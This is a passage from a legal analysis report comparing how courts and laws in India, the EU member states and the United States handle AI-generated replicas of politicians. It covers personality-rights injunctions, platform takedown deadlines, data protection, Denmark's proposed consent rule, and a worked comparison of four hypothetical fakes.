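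Vivekanand Singh asked the Patna High Court, the highest court in Bihar, to have the video removed. He used public interest litigation, which lets a citizen sue without being personally harmed. According to LiveLaw's *Patna High Court Directs Removal Of Bihar Congress's AI-Video* (2025), his lawyer objected that the video had appeared during a period of mourning rituals, and that it showed Modi's mother scolding him for withdrawing most of India's banknotes in 2016, a policy the Supreme Court had upheld. Congress replied that the video did not disrespect her, NDTV reported.

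On 17 September two judges ordered Meta, Google and X not to circulate the video until further notice. They reasoned that a constitutional democracy founded on dignity cannot tolerate "humiliating a sizeable class of persons", according to SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi* (2025). A video about one man and his mother does not obviously humiliate a class of people. The judges later threatened Meta with contempt proceedings, and its lawyer promised to remove the video within 48 hours of receiving the link, according to Asianet Newsable.

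This order is hard to defend. The label made deception unlikely, nobody was selling anything, and the party was criticizing the prime minister's policies. Modi's mother had died, and in 2023 the Delhi High Court had ruled, in a suit over films about the actor Sushant Singh Rajput, that privacy and publicity rights end at death. Many people were understandably offended that a party had put words in a dead woman's mouth. But the cases Prasad relied on require politicians to put up with offensive criticism, and their supporters should have to as well.

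### What separates the outcomes

| Politician | Material | Likely to deceive viewers? | Interim result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tharoor | Cloned voice praising Pakistan | Yes | Blocked, with a broad ban on imitation |
| Kalyan | Merchandise and AI tools | Yes, about his endorsement | Barred |
| Kalyan | Captioned AI clips | Probably not | Left up until the uploaders are heard |
| Gambhir | Fake announcements, morphed videos, merchandise | Yes, at least the announcements | Removal within 36 hours |
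| Chadha | 46 satirical items | Judge did not ask | Left up |
| Chadha | Six vulgar items | Judge did not ask | Removal within two weeks |
| Modi | Labelled video of his late mother | Unlikely | Blocked |

Whether the material was deceptive or commercial explains most of these results. Judges acted quickly against fake statements and unlicensed goods, and left most jokes alone. The exceptions are Chadha's six items and the video of Modi's mother, which judges seem to have acted against because they were offensive.

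The type of claim also matters, perhaps more than it should. A politician who sues for defamation has to meet the strict test in Bloomberg v. Zee. Tharoor sued over his personality rights, and Pushkarna did not apply that test, although her order stops people from publishing in the same way. Tharoor would probably have met it, since he had never said the words in the videos. But a politician with a weaker complaint has an incentive to present it as a personality claim, unless the judge refuses to treat it as one, as Prasad did.

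### Removal in two or three hours

A politician may be able to get a digital replica removed without going to court. Under India's Information Technology Act, platforms have a safe harbour from liability for what their users post only if they follow the government's IT Rules. The government amended those rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after a court order or a government notice. They have two hours, down from 24, if a person complains that a post shows them nude or impersonates them, including with "artificially morphed images". The amendments also introduced labelling duties for AI tools.

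The rule that platforms must act on a complaint within two hours suits a fake minister selling a fraudulent investment, because people may lose their savings while the clip stays online. It works poorly for satire, because a moderator would have to decide whether a clip is impersonation or a joke before the uploader can explain it, possibly at night and in a language the moderator cannot read. In Shreya Singhal v. Union of India (2015), the Supreme Court held that platforms lose their protection from liability only if they ignore a court order or a government notice, partly because a company such as Google cannot judge millions of private requests. The two-hour rule is hard to reconcile with that ruling because it requires platforms to act on private complaints.

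Judges seem to allow platforms more time than the three-hour limit does. More than four months after that limit took effect, Prasad gave the platforms two weeks to remove Chadha's six items.

Parties also answer to the Election Commission, which runs India's elections. In May 2024 it told them to take fake material off their accounts within three hours of learning about it. In January 2025 it asked them to label AI-generated campaign material. In October 2025, shortly before Bihar voted, it told them to make the label cover at least a tenth of the screen, or the first tenth of an audio clip. It also told them not to publish material that, without a person's consent, misrepresents their appearance or voice in a way likely to mislead voters.

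That last instruction is a better rule than Pushkarna's, because it requires consent only where voters might be misled. It would probably have allowed the Congress video, which carried a label. But the Commission addresses its advisories to parties and candidates, so the advisories do little about the anonymous accounts that Tharoor and Chadha complained of.

### Orders without a full hearing

The main criticism of the Delhi orders is that judges make them before anybody has argued the other side. The Supreme Court warned in Bloomberg v. Zee that granting such injunctions "in a cavalier manner" stifles public debate. The defendant in that case was a named news publisher with a lawyer, but a person who posts memes under a pseudonym may never learn of the suit and may not be able to afford a lawyer in Delhi.

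Judges sometimes rule on jokes without hearing from the people who made them. In April 2026, for example, a judge granted an injunction without a full hearing to Sanjiv Goenka, a businessman who owns a cricket team. The judge accepted that parody is protected but found that several AI-generated posts about Goenka went beyond protected parody, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Personality Rights in the Digital Age* (2026).

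The cases of Kalyan and his son show how much it can matter whether anyone opposes a takedown request. The same senior lawyer, J. Sai Deepak, represented both, a month apart. In the father's case, lawyers for Google and Meta argued that some of the links were parody or fan accounts, and Arora left them up. In the son's case, lawyers for the same companies agreed to comply, and the whole takedown list stood, including the cheetah. Different judges heard the two cases, so the comparison is imperfect. But a platform has little reason to pay lawyers to defend a stranger's joke, so uploaders cannot rely on that defense.

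Pushkarna's order relies on platforms in the same way. Tharoor can notify X and Meta of new links to similar content, and he has to return to court only if the platforms object.

These orders can also last a long time. Under India's code of civil procedure, judges who grant an injunction without notice must try to decide the matter within 30 days. Pushkarna set her next hearing for 13 October, five months after her order, and Arora set hers for the following May. But Gedela scheduled a hearing less than two weeks after his order and asked the lawyers on both sides to help him work out a proper procedure for such cases.

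Judges have reasonable grounds for issuing quick orders against scams and fake endorsements, because many of the defendants are fraudsters who would never come to court, and waiting for them would give them more time to steal. This does not justify quick orders against everything else on a plaintiff's list. Arora's order for Kalyan is a workable model. She dealt with the sellers and the AI tools immediately, and postponed her decision on the clips until the uploaders could answer.

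## What control do officials have in the European Union?

No European law gives officials a general right over their own face and voice. Each member state protects them through its own personality rights, which its judges must balance against free expression. The European Union adds data protection rules, which treat a recognisable face or voice as personal data, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms handle complaints about illegal posts. Denmark wants to go further and require consent for realistic replicas of anyone, including politicians.

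### Private life against free expression

When a politician sues over a picture or a clip, national judges balance two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds every EU member state. Article 8 protects private life, which the European Court of Human Rights interprets to include a person's image and reputation. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, which governments may restrict only by law and only where necessary in a democratic society, for instance to protect other people's reputations.

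Officials start with less control than private people over how they are portrayed. In Lingens v. Austria (1986), the European Court of Human Rights held that politicians must tolerate more criticism, and ruled for a journalist whom Austrian courts had fined for calling Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's conduct immoral and undignified. In Von Hannover v. Germany (no. 2) (2012), a case about holiday photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco, it told national courts to consider, among other things, whether a publication contributes to a debate of general interest and how well known the person is. Both factors usually count against a minister who objects to a publication.

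The European Court of Human Rights' closest case to a digital replica is about a painting. In 1998 a Vienna gallery showed a painting by Otto Mühl of public figures having sex. Mühl had painted the naked bodies but used enlarged newspaper photographs for the faces. One face belonged to Walter Meischberger, a politician from the Austrian Freedom Party, and Austrian courts banned the gallery from showing the painting again. In Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria (2007), the court held by four votes to three that the ban violated Article 10. The majority saw the painting as satire that was not meant to depict real events.

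That reasoning does not apply to a realistic fake. The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on one yet, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), so national courts have had to work from older cases about photographs, advertisements and dolls.

### A German minister in a car advertisement

Germany's Art Copyright Act of 1907 forbids publishing a person's picture without their consent or, for ten years after their death, their relatives' consent. The act was partly a response to the scandal caused by two photographers who got into Otto von Bismarck's room after he died and photographed his corpse. It exempts pictures of assemblies and processions, and pictures from "the sphere of contemporary history", which include most pictures of officials at public events. Neither exemption applies if publication would harm a legitimate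 interest of the person shown.

Oskar Lafontaine tested the exemption after he resigned as finance minister in March 1999, less than five months into the job. The car rental company Sixt ran a newspaper advertisement with portraits of the cabinet, crossed out Lafontaine's, and added that it also leased cars to employees on probation. Lafontaine sued for the fee he could have charged for appearing, and courts in Hamburg awarded him €100,000. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the award in 2006, reasoning that the advertisement was a joke about a current political event and did not suggest that he recommended Sixt.

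That ruling protects much political humour, even in advertisements for car rental. But Sixt had used a real portrait, and German judges are stricter about altered ones. A business magazine had put the head of Ron Sommer, then chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on the body of a man sitting on a crumbling letter T. Readers could see that the scene was invented, but not that the magazine had also stretched his face by about 5%. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned a judgment against Sommer, because people assume that a photograph shows a face as it is, and free speech does not protect an alteration that viewers cannot detect. Sommer held no public office, but the court's reasoning fits a realistic fake of a minister well.

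In November 2023 the Center for Political Beauty, a group of activist artists, published a video in which a replica of German Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that his government would seek a ban on the far-right party Alternative for Germany. In February 2024, at the federal government's request, a Berlin court barred the group from spreading the video.

The Art Copyright Act covers only pictures, but German courts protect voices under a broader personality right that they have developed. In 2025 a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to the actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German, because a YouTuber had narrated two videos with an AI imitation of his voice. Protection of voices is less consistent elsewhere. Swedish advertising law, for example, covers a person's name and image but not their voice, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*.

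### A French president's wedding

French judges derived the right to one's image from Article 9 of the Civil Code, which says that everyone has a right to respect for their private life. People can normally stop others from publishing their picture, with exceptions for news and public debate.

In January 2008, days before President Nicolas Sarkozy married the singer and former model Carla Bruni, the airline Ryanair printed a photograph of the couple in the newspaper Le Parisien, with a speech bubble in which Bruni said that with Ryanair her whole family could come to her wedding. Both sued, and on 5 February a Paris judge awarded Sarkozy the symbolic one euro he had asked for. The judge awarded Bruni €60,000 of the €500,000 she had asked for, because she had earned money from her image and Ryanair had used it without paying her.

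Ryanair and Sixt had used politicians' faces in much the same way, and their jokes were about equally harmless. The courts ruled differently partly because Lafontaine's resignation was a political event, while a wedding, even a president's, is part of private life. Ryanair had also invented a quotation, although nobody could have thought it was real.

President Sarkozy had less success later that year, when a publisher sold a voodoo doll of him with pins and a manual. A court refused to ban the doll. On appeal, judges in Paris also let the sale continue, but they found that encouraging people to stick pins in the doll offended his dignity, and ordered the publisher to say so on the box.

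### Criminal offences in France and Italy

France also has a criminal offence aimed directly at replicas. Article 226-8 of the Penal Code had long made it a crime to publish an undisclosed montage of someone's words or image without their consent. In May 2024 parliament extended it to algorithm-generated visual or audio content. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 if the offender used an online service.

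The French offence applies only if the person replicated did not consent, the material is not obviously artificial, and the person sharing it did not say that it was artificial. Christopher Kohls, whose labelled video of Kamala Harris led to litigation in California and Minnesota, would therefore have faced little legal risk under it. The offence also covers showing a replica to "a third party", not only to the public. Its wording includes the voicemails in a cloned Rubio voice sent on Signal, which the NO FAKES Act probably would not cover.

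Italy's law on artificial intelligence, in force since October 2025, added Article 612-quater to the Criminal Code. The article makes it a crime to cause a person unjust harm by passing on or publishing, without their consent, images, video or voices of them made or altered with AI, if the material could deceive people about whether it is genuine. The sentence is one to five years in prison.

Prosecutors can normally act only if the victim complains, but they can act on their own initiative if the victim is a public authority targeted because of their official functions. This may help a judge or mayor who is afraid to complain about an extortionist. It also lets the state prosecute someone over a video of a minister who has not asked for a prosecution. The requirements of deception and unjust harm protect obvious satire, but the article has no express exception for it, so a satirist whose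 video a prosecutor considers deceptive and harmful risks a minimum sentence of a year.

### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable living people across the EU. A recording of a minister's voice counts as personal data. The Danish ministry considers that a replica can count too if somebody could identify the person from it, even when the words in it are false.

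The GDPR requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal ground. Without the minister's consent, the maker of a replica would usually have to show a legitimate interest that the minister's rights do not override. A satirist could make that argument, but a fraudster could not. The GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data apply when somebody uses technical processing to identify a person, so they probably do not cover cloning a voice to make it speak.

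An official who knows the maker's identity can request a copy of the data and ask where the maker got it and who has received it. The official can object to further use and demand that the maker erase the clip, the source recordings and probably the voice model, because it encodes one identifiable person's voice. The maker normally has a month to answer. If the maker refuses, the official can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court, which can award compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The official does not have to prove that the clip sold anything or damaged a reputation.

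The GDPR exempts a "purely personal or household activity", so someone who clones the prime minister's voice for a birthday party and plays the clip only to the guests has no obligations to the prime minister under the regulation. The exemption ends when the clip goes online. In Lindqvist (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law, held that a Swedish church volunteer could not claim it for a web page about her colleagues, since anyone on the internet could read the page. The person who left the Rubio voicemails could not claim it either, because impersonating a secretary of state to foreign ministers is not a personal or household activity, but nobody can contact that person to assert GDPR rights without knowing who they are.

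Exemptions for journalism limit the claim much more. The GDPR requires member states to exempt journalistic, academic, artistic and literary work where this is necessary to protect free expression. The Court of Justice interprets journalism broadly. In Buivids (2019), a man had filmed officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube. The court held that this might count as journalism even though he was not a professional journalist, but added that not everything people post online does. In Denmark, data protection rules do not apply where they would conflict with freedom of expression.

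Data protection therefore works best against makers whom officials can rarely find, such as fraudsters, and worst against newspapers, comedians and rival parties, which are easy to find.

A recent ruling may let officials hold some websites responsible instead. In Russmedia (2025), someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court of Justice held that the marketplace was itself responsible under the GDPR. Before publishing advertisements that contain sensitive data, it must check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's consent, and it cannot rely on the EU's safe harbour to avoid this duty. Political opinions are also sensitive data, so an official could argue that the ruling covers a paid advertisement in which a replica of them endorses a party. It is much less clear whether the ruling covers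 ordinary social media posts.

### Denmark's consent rule

On 26 June 2025 the Danish government and six other parties agreed to protect people against digital imitations by amending the Copyright Act. Denmark then sent a draft to the European Commission. Its new section 73a would require a person's consent before anyone could make a realistic digitally generated imitation of their appearance, voice, movements or other physical characteristics available to the public. The rule would protect everyone, including foreigners, so a French minister could rely on it in Denmark.

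The ministry justifies the rule partly by arguing, in the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, that replicas of prominent politicians and civil servants can undermine democracy, which depends on people trusting that a statement came from the person who seems to be making it.

An imitation is realistic if people could confuse it with the real person. According to the ministry, a replica of a politician with neon green skin and pink eyes would probably fall outside the rule, but discreet fangs or elven ears might not be enough to exempt it. A replica clearly labelled as one will not normally be covered. This is the opposite of the NO FAKES Act's approach to labels, and it suits replicas of politicians better.

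Consent has to be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and whoever publishes the replica has to prove it. People can withdraw consent at any time and in any form. Withdrawal does not make earlier publication unlawful, and if the consent was part of a contract, ordinary contract law governs any other consequences. These terms would have strengthened the position of Anila Bisha, whose face the Albanian government used for a digital minister, because the government would have had to show that she had specifically agreed to the ministerial role. The rule would not apply to agreements made before it took effect.

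The protection lasts until 50 years after the end of the year in which the person dies. The ministry wants to protect surviving relatives and to stop replicas from distorting the historical record while memories are fresh. The second reason is stronger for politicians. The draft applies the Copyright Act's inheritance rules to performers' rights but not to this protection, so it is unclear who could consent or complain on behalf of a dead prime minister. If nobody can consent, a party could not publish a realistic replica of its late founder until the protection expires.

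Section 73a covers only publication, so people may make a replica and show it at a private party. It would also not cover a cloned voicemail sent to one minister, which Danish prosecutors would have to treat as identity theft or fraud. Journalists may show a replica that is already public when this is a natural and necessary part of covering the news, but not just as an illustration or for entertainment.

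The draft has no criminal penalty for breaking the rule. The Star's *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025), an Associated Press report, quoted the ministry as saying that violators would not face fines or imprisonment, although they might owe compensation. A court could also order the removal of the clip. Because nobody can go to prison, the ministry could make the rule strict enough to cover a person who carelessly shares a convincing replica, believing it to be genuine, as well as the person who made it.

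| | France (Article 226-8) | Italy (Article 612-quater) | Denmark (draft section 73a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true besides missing consent | Not obvious or disclosed that it is artificial | Could deceive, and causes unjust harm | Realistic enough to confuse |
| Private message to one person | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Clearly labelled replica | Lawful | Probably lawful | Usually lawful |
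| Maximum penalty | Two years and €45,000 if online | Five years | None |

### "Criticism of power" and dangerous misinformation

The Danish rule does not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, "criticism of power" or social criticism. The ministry adds that judges should consider who the target is, since politicians and prominent officials have to put up with more than other people.

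The ministry defines everything on the list, including "criticism of power", as a clear expression of humour, entertainment or ridicule, so the phrase covers less than it seems to. An opposition party might therefore need the prime minister's consent for a serious video in which a replica of the prime minister admits to breaking a promise, unless the party labels the video clearly enough to avoid confusion. Using a label or a joke would be safer, and using both would be safer still.

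Even satire loses its exemption if it is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as life, health, privacy, reputation or property. One of the ministry's examples is a replica of a chief of police urging people to take the law into their own hands. Another is a replica of a well-known person encouraging specific, significant financial transactions, like the fake Mark Carney that Judy Skene saw. The exemption is lost even if the person who published the clip didn't know it was dangerous.

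Politicians would rely most on the danger to reputation. The ministry suggests that a caricature might go too far if it could cost someone their job, or seriously affect their public image by linking them to illegal or widely condemned acts. Voters remove politicians for all sorts of reasons, and satirists often accuse politicians of things that most people condemn. But the ministry does not regard something that is clearly a caricature as dangerous, even if what it conveys is false, so most disputes would be about whether the caricature was clear. For a video, the ministry wants both the picture and the sound to make the joke clear, because people often watch clips with the sound off.

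Justitia, a Danish civil liberties think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation" and that the provision might therefore apply to satire and criticism of power. A member of parliament's culture committee raised this objection with the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del, Spørgsmål 29*, and asked whether the government had documented any case in which a deepfake had threatened Danish democracy.

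When culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the bill in October 2026, she said that somebody had turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She also said that hundreds of fake posts about Greenland had misused Karsten Hønge, a politician from the Socialist People's Party, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). These examples show an intrusion more clearly than a threat to democracy. Stampe accepted that a video like the one of her might carry the word "satire" at the end or appear on a satire page, but she still found it very intrusive and worried that people might take it for her. She might well lose a case over such a video under her own bill, depending on how clear the joke was. She admitted that it would be difficult to draw the line and said the courts would have to do it.

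### Notices that work only in Denmark

In practice, a platform's moderator would be the first to decide whether a replica is illegal. The Danish parties' main aim was to get replicas removed through the DSA, which requires platforms to let anyone report illegal content. EU and national law determine what counts as illegal. A clip of a minister is not illegal just because it is false, so a platform can reject a complaint based only on falsity. Section 73a would let the minister report the clip as a breach of a specific provision of Danish law.

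Under Article 16 of the DSA, the minister's office would have to give the exact location of the clip, a name and email address, a statement of good faith and a reasoned explanation of why the clip is illegal. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, stresses that the explanation must be precise and well substantiated. The platform loses its safe harbour if it knows that a post is illegal and does not act quickly. But a notice establishes that knowledge only if a careful platform could tell that the post is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A notice should therefore work quickly against an unlabelled clip of a minister selling cryptocurrency, but slowly or not at all against a joke.

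The DSA is also fairer to uploaders than the American bill. A platform must tell the uploader why it removed a clip, and larger platforms must offer a free internal appeal that doesn't require a notary. Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal. Regulators can fine a platform that systematically ignores its duties up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A single unanswered complaint from a Danish politician is unlikely to lead to a fine, since regulators look at a platform's systems more than at individual posts.

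The rule would apply only in Denmark. When the parties made their agreement, the Danish culture ministry acknowledged that a clip might disappear for users in Denmark but remain available to people who open the platform from another country. The draft does not cover the Faroe Islands, and it would apply in Greenland only if the government extended it by royal decree. Without that extension, platforms could keep showing the fake Hønge posts about Greenland to people in Greenland.

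Politicians can sometimes get a wider order by suing for defamation. After a Facebook user insulted Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then leader of the Austrian Greens, the Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering a platform to remove a defamatory post worldwide, along with identical and nearly identical copies. Many replicas of politicians are not defamatory, however, so politicians cannot use this route against them.

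### Is copyright the right home?

Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright professor, made the best-known criticism of the bill in an August 2025 blog post, calling it the "right idea" in the "wrong legal framework". Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del, Spørgsmål 26* (2025) put his criticism to the minister and asked about the apparent paradox that copyright exists to help people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, while the bill is supposed to stop people from sharing imitations.

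*EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the European Commission also questioned whether intellectual property law was the right tool for protecting personal characteristics. It says the Commission asked Denmark to revise the draft because it risked breaching EU rules, expanding platforms' liability and being inconsistent with the AI Act, the EU law that also requires makers of deepfakes to disclose them. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) describes the Commission's views, sent on 3 February, as comments. Under the directive on notifying such drafts, a government must take comments into account as far as possible, but they do not block a bill.

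The ministry replies in the draft that section 73a is not really copyright. It calls the right a personal one, excludes it from the collective licensing that copyright owners use, and would rename the law the "Copyright etc. Act". It put the rule in the Copyright Act because the rule closely resembles a new right for performers in the same draft, and because the act already governs much of the material that people use to make replicas.

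This reply mostly answers Hugenholtz's point about licensing, but it gives little reason to put the rule in the Copyright Act. The DSA applies to anything illegal, so parliament could have used the Criminal Code or a short separate law instead. Copyright may have one practical advantage. EU rules generally stop a member state from imposing its own stricter law on an online service based in another member state, and many large platforms have their European base in Ireland. Copyright is exempt from these rules. But the more firmly the ministry insists that section 73a is not copyright, the harder it becomes to claim the exemption.

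Politicians would not get the same protection as singers under the Copyright Act, either. The draft would make large sharing platforms liable for imitations of artistic performances in the same way as for pirated songs, and performers could claim payment for the use. Section 73a has neither provision. A minister might qualify as a performer if somebody faked an audiobook of the minister's memoir, because the ministry counts an author's reading as a performance, but a fake press conference would fall under Section 73a.

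The other criticism is that the bill adds little. Danish law already punishes identity theft with up to six months in prison, including when somebody improperly manipulates a person's appearance using their name and picture, and the government's notes to that provision mention deepfakes. Defamation law, marketing law, data protection and two unwritten principles about the use of people's pictures cover much of the rest. EPRS also noted the overlap.

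The ministry answers that its rule would fill the gaps between these laws. Unlike identity theft law, it requires neither intent nor impropriety, and unlike marketing law, it covers people who are not selling anything. The ministry also wants to give people a clear legal basis to cite to a platform. The IPKat's *Deepfakes* supports this point, describing protection in most countries as fragmented between criminal law, case law and personality rights, with an uncertain result.

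A politician who is prepared to sue over a convincing fake probably already has a good enough case in Denmark. A short consent rule would make a difference when officials report fakes of themselves, because a moderator who has to decide in minutes can apply it more easily than two unwritten principles and a clause about impropriety.

Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, has turned to trade marks to curb misuse of her identity, although experts doubt that they would protect her from much, according to World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026). A trade mark mainly stops other people from using a sign to sell things, so it might help against a fake investment advertisement but not against a fake speech.

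### Three start dates

Denmark's first draft, in July 2025, would have taken effect on 31 March 2026, according to AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025). The version sent to the Commission moved the date to 1 July 2026, but that date also passed without the law taking effect. Under the Danish constitution, bills lapse if parliament has not passed them by the end of its annual session or by an election, so the government had to start again.

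Stampe introduced the new bill on 8 October 2026, and it would take effect on 1 January 2027. By then the government had changed, but her party, the Social Liberals, had backed the 2025 agreement from opposition. The new bill keeps the consent rule, the separate protection for performers and the exception for satire and for political or social criticism. It also keeps the limit on that exception where misinformation seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

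The bill's supporters hope that other countries will copy it. Karen Rønde, who runs an organisation that negotiates with technology companies for Danish publishers, calls it a valuable starting point for Europe in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (2026), because people should not lose control of their identities just because impersonation has become cheap. Olson (2026), a partner at an intellectual property firm, also suggests in the sponsored article *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* that Denmark may lead the way for similar protections elsewhere.

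Other governments have so far accepted that a convincing replica needs consent, but have not adopted the Danish rule. France and Italy made lack of consent a condition of criminal offences. In January 2026, Spain's government approved a draft update to its 1982 law on honour, privacy and image, an approach that keeps replicas out of copyright law. The Netherlands has come closest to Denmark, with a proposal that would protect people for 70 years after death, according to *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025). It was one of the two bills that Hugenholtz criticised.

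## How would the same four fakes be treated in the United States, India and the EU?

Ida Moen is an imaginary finance minister running for re-election, and four replicas of her appear during the campaign. A comedian posts a song in which her cloned voice declares love for the tax code, and no listener could mistake it for her. An advertisement on a social network shows her recommending an investment scheme that does not exist. Two days before the vote, an anonymous account posts an unlabelled video in which she confesses to taking a bribe. Finally, somebody uses her cloned voice to phone a civil servant in her ministry and ask for an unpublished budget paper.

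Moen is a minister in a state government in India, a minister in a national government in the EU, and an elected state treasurer in the United States, which has no ministers. The table covers only law in force in early December 2026, so it omits the NO FAKES Act and Denmark's consent rule.

| Fake | Place | Who can act, and on what ground | Maker's likely defence | Speed of removal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
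| Song | US | Moen, but her claims would fail | Parody, First Amendment | Only if the platform chooses | None |
| Song | India | Moen: personality rights, defamation, complaint to platform | Satire | Hours to weeks, if at all | Possibly a block before trial |
| Song | EU | Moen: national personality rights, data protection | Satire, artistic expression | Platform would probably refuse | Usually none |
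| Advertisement | US | Moen: right of publicity. Prosecutors and victims: fraud | None that works | Only if the platform chooses, in most states | Damages, profits, prison |
| Advertisement | India | Moen: personality rights, passing off. Police: cheating | None that works | Two hours after her complaint, three after an official order | Block, damages, prison |
| Advertisement | EU | Moen: personality rights, data protection. Prosecutors: fraud | None that works | Prompt after a valid notice, with no fixed deadline | Removal, damages, prison |
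| Confession | US | Moen: defamation, and an election-deepfake law in some states | First Amendment | Rarely before the vote | Damages, long afterwards |
| Confession | India | Moen: defamation, personality rights. Government: notice to platform | Satire | Same limits as for the advertisement | Block, maker's details, damages |
| Confession | EU | Moen: personality rights, defamation. Prosecutors in France and Italy | Satire | Days to months | Removal, damages, prison in some countries |
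| Call | US | Prosecutors: mostly state impersonation law | No intent to deceive | Nothing to remove | Fine or prison |
| Call | India | Police: posing as a public servant, cheating | No intent to deceive | Nothing to remove | Fine or prison |
| Call | EU | Prosecutors: replica offences in France and Italy, identity or fraud offences elsewhere | No intent to deceive | Nothing to remove | Fine or prison |

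### Where the results differ

The call is a crime in all three places, so the legal differences are small. French prosecutors have the most fitting charge, because their offence covers a replica played to a single person. In the United States, if the civil servant took the call on her mobile phone, she could probably also sue the caller for $500 under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, because she never agreed to hear an artificial voice. Prosecutors and the civil servant would both have to identify the caller first.

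The advertisement is also unlawful everywhere, but Moen's chances of holding the platform responsible vary, even within the United States. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity falls under Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims. In Hepp v. Facebook (2021), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, let a television newsreader sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applies the exception only to federal intellectual property claims. Moen could therefore sue the platform if she were treasurer of Pennsylvania, but probably not if she were treasurer of California.

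The three systems differ most over the confession. In the United States she would have a strong defamation case, since whoever made the video knew it was false. But American judges very rarely block speech before a trial, so she might win damages long after losing the election. In Minnesota a candidate could ask for an injunction under the state's deepfake law, and the judge would have a weekend to consider a constitutional question that the federal appeals court left open.

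India gives Moen several ways to have the video blocked before polling day. Pawan Kalyan, the deputy chief minister who sued over his personality rights, also brought a defamation suit in which a court ordered platforms to block material before trial. The court later extended the order to further links, according to his lawyers' account on Chambers, a legal directory. Moen might not need a judge, because platforms must also obey government notices within three hours. States sent about 82% of the links that Indian authorities submitted for takedown between March and July 2026, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026). The central government published that figure to rebut a claim that it was suppressing news of protests. Moen's own colleagues could send the notice, which is worrying because they could also have a real video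 removed.

In France, a 2018 law lets a judge act against false claims in the three months before a national election, and the judge must rule within 48 hours. A ruling requested on the day the confession appeared could arrive on polling day. The law covers only false claims spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means, so a single anonymous post might not qualify. German courts can also issue interim orders, but the one against the fake Olaf Scholz video came about three months after the video was published, though the government may have caused part of the delay.

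Moen would have the best chance of suppressing the song in India, where the result depends heavily on the judge. In *Swami Ramdev versus John Doe (s) and Ors* (Delhi High Court, 2026), a yoga teacher whose company sells herbal remedies objected to posts that showed doctors treating him, with captions mocking him for turning to conventional medicine after promoting his own products. X's lawyer argued that the posts on X were satire about a man who had called conventional medicine a "stupid and bankrupt science". Justice Jyoti Singh still gave X and Meta 72 hours to remove twelve posts of this kind, before the people who had posted them could answer. She also ordered X to block an account that X's lawyer said had one follower. She did not explain why the joke fell outside the protection for satire.

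Another judge of the same court had taken the opposite approach a few months earlier. Delhi High Court (2025) required the plaintiffs in a similar case to sue separately over parody, satire and criticism, so that a judge could hear both sides. Under that approach, the comedian could at least defend the song in court.

### What the two bills would change

The NO FAKES Act would affect the confession most, because a notice from Moen's office would probably keep it offline until after the vote. The bill would also let her act against the platform over the advertisement in every state, including California.

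If Moen were Danish, Denmark's bill would strengthen Moen's notices about the confession and the advertisement. Both bills exempt satire like the song, and neither would cover the call, which is probably the most dangerous of the four fakes for the government itself.

### Speakers, speed and variation

American law protects the comedian from Moen better than Indian or European law does, but it offers little protection from the platform. In the United States, a platform may delete the song for almost any reason. A comedian who mainly worries about removal may be better off in the EU, where they could rely on the DSA's protections for uploaders.

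Indian law sets the shortest deadlines, but Indian judges do not always act quickly. Raghav Chadha waited almost six weeks for a ruling. Judges still often issue orders without hearing the maker, and the wording can be very broad. In October 2026 Kangana Ranaut, a film star and BJP member of parliament, won an order against AI deepfakes and false quotations (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights*). The order also bars the defendants from using her speeches without permission (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Delhi HC Orders Removal Of Fake, Obscene Content Targeting Kangana Ranaut*). Applied literally, this could stop a critic from replaying what she told parliament.

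Speakers in India can sometimes get a removal reversed. In August 2026 the Supreme Court ordered Meta to restore the Facebook and Instagram accounts of the Aam Aadmi Party's Gujarat branch. The party said it had lost them without notice shortly before local elections, according to Choudhury's *Supreme Court directs Meta to restore Gujarat AAP wing’s Instagram and Facebook accounts*. Most comedians cannot afford to take such a case to the Supreme Court.

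European outcomes vary by member state, especially for the confession and the call. The differences are mostly in criminal penalties and procedure, since every member state protects private life and satire under the same human rights treaty. American states disagree about whether Moen has a claim at all. Her position changes between Pennsylvania and California, and between Minnesota and states with no election-deepfake law.

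### A clip made in one country and watched in another

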